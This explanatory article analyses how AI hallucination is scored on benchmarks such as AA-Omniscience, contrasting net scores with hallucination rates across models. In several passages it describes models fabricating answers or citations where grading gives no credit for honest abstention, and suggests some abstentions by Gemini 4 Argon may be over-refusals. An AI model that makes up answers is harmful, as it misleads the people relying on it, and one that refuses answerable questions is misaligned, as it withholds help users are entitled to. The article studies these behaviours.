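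At launch, the best models scored barely above 0. Anthropic's models led by giving fewer wrong answers when they lacked the right one, whereas OpenAI's and xAI's owed their scores more to accuracy. In spring 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a top score of 33, by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. In the October 2026 results in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 54. The new version dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the rise probably understates the improvement. Leaked questions don't seem to explain the rise, because across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions correlated at 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average.

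OpenAI argued in 2025 that a few separate hallucination tests would change little, because developers would still compete on accuracy in the main evaluations. Artificial Analysis has partly addressed this problem by adding AA-Omniscience to its general index of model ability. In version 4.0 of the index, AA-Omniscience and other new tests replaced MMLU-Pro and two others.

Anthropic has also adopted a penalty of 1 for errors. Kalai and colleagues report that the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 uses a "net score" of this kind, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 compares models by net accuracy. Kalai and colleagues think this is arguably better than no penalty, but a single threshold of 50% will not suit every use.

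Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, in the version that Artificial Analysis runs, gives no credit to a document that contains a material hallucination, even if the document meets every requirement. This rule favors leaving out a doubtful citation if the document would pass without it. But the lowest possible score is zero, so a model that would otherwise fail loses nothing by making the citation up.

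There is much less evidence that developers have adopted open rubrics themselves, and scoring by success alone remains common. Google's announcement of Gemini 3 used plain accuracy on SimpleQA as a headline result, contrary to what the benchmark's creators intended, according to Kalai and colleagues. FrontierCode 2.0, a newer programming test, grades a model on whether a project's maintainer would merge its change, so a model that honestly reports it could not solve the problem presumably scores no higher than one that submits a bad patch.

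### What a hallucination rate measures

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which people often mistake for the share of all questions that a model gets wrong. The actual definition is

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)

Questions the model gets right don't enter the calculation. The table compares this rate with two others for three leading models. The shares of right and wrong answers are published or were calculated from published figures. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, was right on 68% of questions and had a net score of 46, so it was wrong on 22%. The GPT-5.5 figures come from the spring, before the benchmark changed. All figures are percentages, and rounding affects the totals.

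| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 59 | 68 | 57 |
| Wrong | 5 | 22 | 37 |
| Abstained or partly right | 37 | 10 | 6 |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly (hallucination rate) | 11 | 69 | 86 |
| Wrong, as a share of all right and wrong answers | 7 | 24 | 39 |

GPT-5.5 was wrong on 37% of all the questions. Its hallucination rate was higher, at 86%, because that rate covers only the questions it didn't answer correctly, and it seldom abstained on those.

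The hallucination rate can rise even when a model gives no more wrong answers. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 20. Its hallucination rate is 50%. If it then learns the answers to 15 of the questions it used to decline, it gets 75 right, still gets 20 wrong and abstains on five, so its rate rises to 80%.

Comparing rates between models can mislead in the same way. *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a developer's blog post, quotes rates of 86% for GPT-5.5 and 28% for the open model GLM-5.2, and concludes that GPT-5.5 hallucinates three times as much. The post doesn't give the accuracy this comparison needs. If GLM-5.2 had answered 30% of questions correctly, for instance, it would have answered about 20% incorrectly, and GPT-5.5 slightly less than twice as many.

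A low hallucination rate may also reflect ignorance. Shortly before the October update, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate listed by Artificial Analysis, at 1%. OpenAI has pointed out that a small model can more easily identify what it can't answer. A model that has learned no Māori can decline every question in Māori, while one that has learned a little has to judge each question separately. A model that declined everything would have a hallucination rate of 0% and a net score of 0.

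The net score avoids most of these problems, but it depends on the penalty. Claude Fable 5.1 gave about nine more right answers per 100 questions than Gemini 4 Carbon and about 17 more wrong ones, so it would lead at any penalty below about 0.54. At a penalty of 3, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2. At a penalty of 9, Carbon would still be above zero, at about 18, and Fable 5.1 would be at −130. Carbon would therefore pass the test that all four models failed in the open-rubric experiment, though on different questions.

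### Other recent models

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the earlier version of AA-Omniscience with a net score of 44. It was not among the three most accurate entries or the three with the lowest hallucination rates, so it answered between about 50% and 65% of questions correctly and between about 6% and 21% incorrectly. Even at 21%, it gave far fewer wrong answers than GPT-5.5.

Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate on the new version, 4%, but its net score was not in the top three, so it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly. It answered 2% to 4% incorrectly and abstained or gave a partial answer on at least half. Some of those abstentions may be over-refusals, since Carbon, from the same family, answered more questions correctly.

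By contrast, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1, abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without search. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower, though within the margin of error. If its knowledge hadn't changed, the extra answers were right about half the time or a little less. Extra answers with that accuracy make almost no difference to the score at a penalty of 1 but would clearly lower it at a penalty of 3. Similarly, *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article, reports that Claude Fable 5 ranked first on AA-Omniscience for both accuracy and net score but only 15th for avoiding hallucination, which means that many rivals were more likely to abstain when they didn't have the right answer.

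An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, was much more cautious on one test. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the model's April 2026 system card, gives results for questions in 12 languages, taken from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language. The model was wrong on 12.1% and unsure on 55.2%, which leaves about 33% right. On SimpleQA Verified, Google's revised version of SimpleQA, it was right on 70.2% of questions, but that figure doesn't show how the rest divided between errors and abstentions.

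OpenAI has also measured errors in longer responses. An AI grader with web access checked responses to prompts designed to resemble ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Aigazine reports that 0.8% of claims by GPT-5.2, an older model, were wrong and that 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error, compared with 1.5% and 8.8% for GPT-5.1. Neither measure counts abstentions, and a model could lower the first by adding safe claims without making fewer errors. These percentages can't be compared with AA-Omniscience scores, because AA-Omniscience asks difficult questions that most models often get wrong.

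### Inferring the effect of training

Developers publish very little about the training behind these results. According to the training section of Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1, the model went through post-training and fine-tuning to align its behaviour with the company's written principles, but the section doesn't explain how that training scored abstentions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful differences in the equivalent section of the next model's card.

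Comparisons between released models can still show that limited knowledge doesn't force a model to fabricate as often as GPT-5.5 did. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly and 37% incorrectly, while Gemini 4 Carbon answered 59% correctly and 5% incorrectly. The two models were tested on different versions of the benchmark, but the differences are too small to explain the gap in wrong answers.

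The cause of the gap is much less certain. Google may have rewarded abstention in training, used different demonstrations, or had the model check its answers before replying. Pretraining may have given Carbon a clearer signal of which of its answers are likely to be right. Scores also depend on test settings, such as how long a model reasons and, for Fable 5.1, the use of a fallback model on some requests. These comparisons also leave out base models, so they can't show which fabrications alignment training added and which it failed to remove.

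Accuracy isn't a clean measure of knowledge either, as Claude Opus 4.5's rise from 37% to 46% shows. Open rubrics could help, because a test that asks for a best guess comes closer to measuring how much a model can recall, while the same questions with a penalty for errors measure how well it acts on its uncertainty. If a new model matched its predecessor on the first test and beat it on the second, it would probably be handling uncertainty better. To find out which stage of training produced the improvement, researchers would need copies of the model from before and after each stage. Such copies have been released for Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, but not for the leading commercial models.
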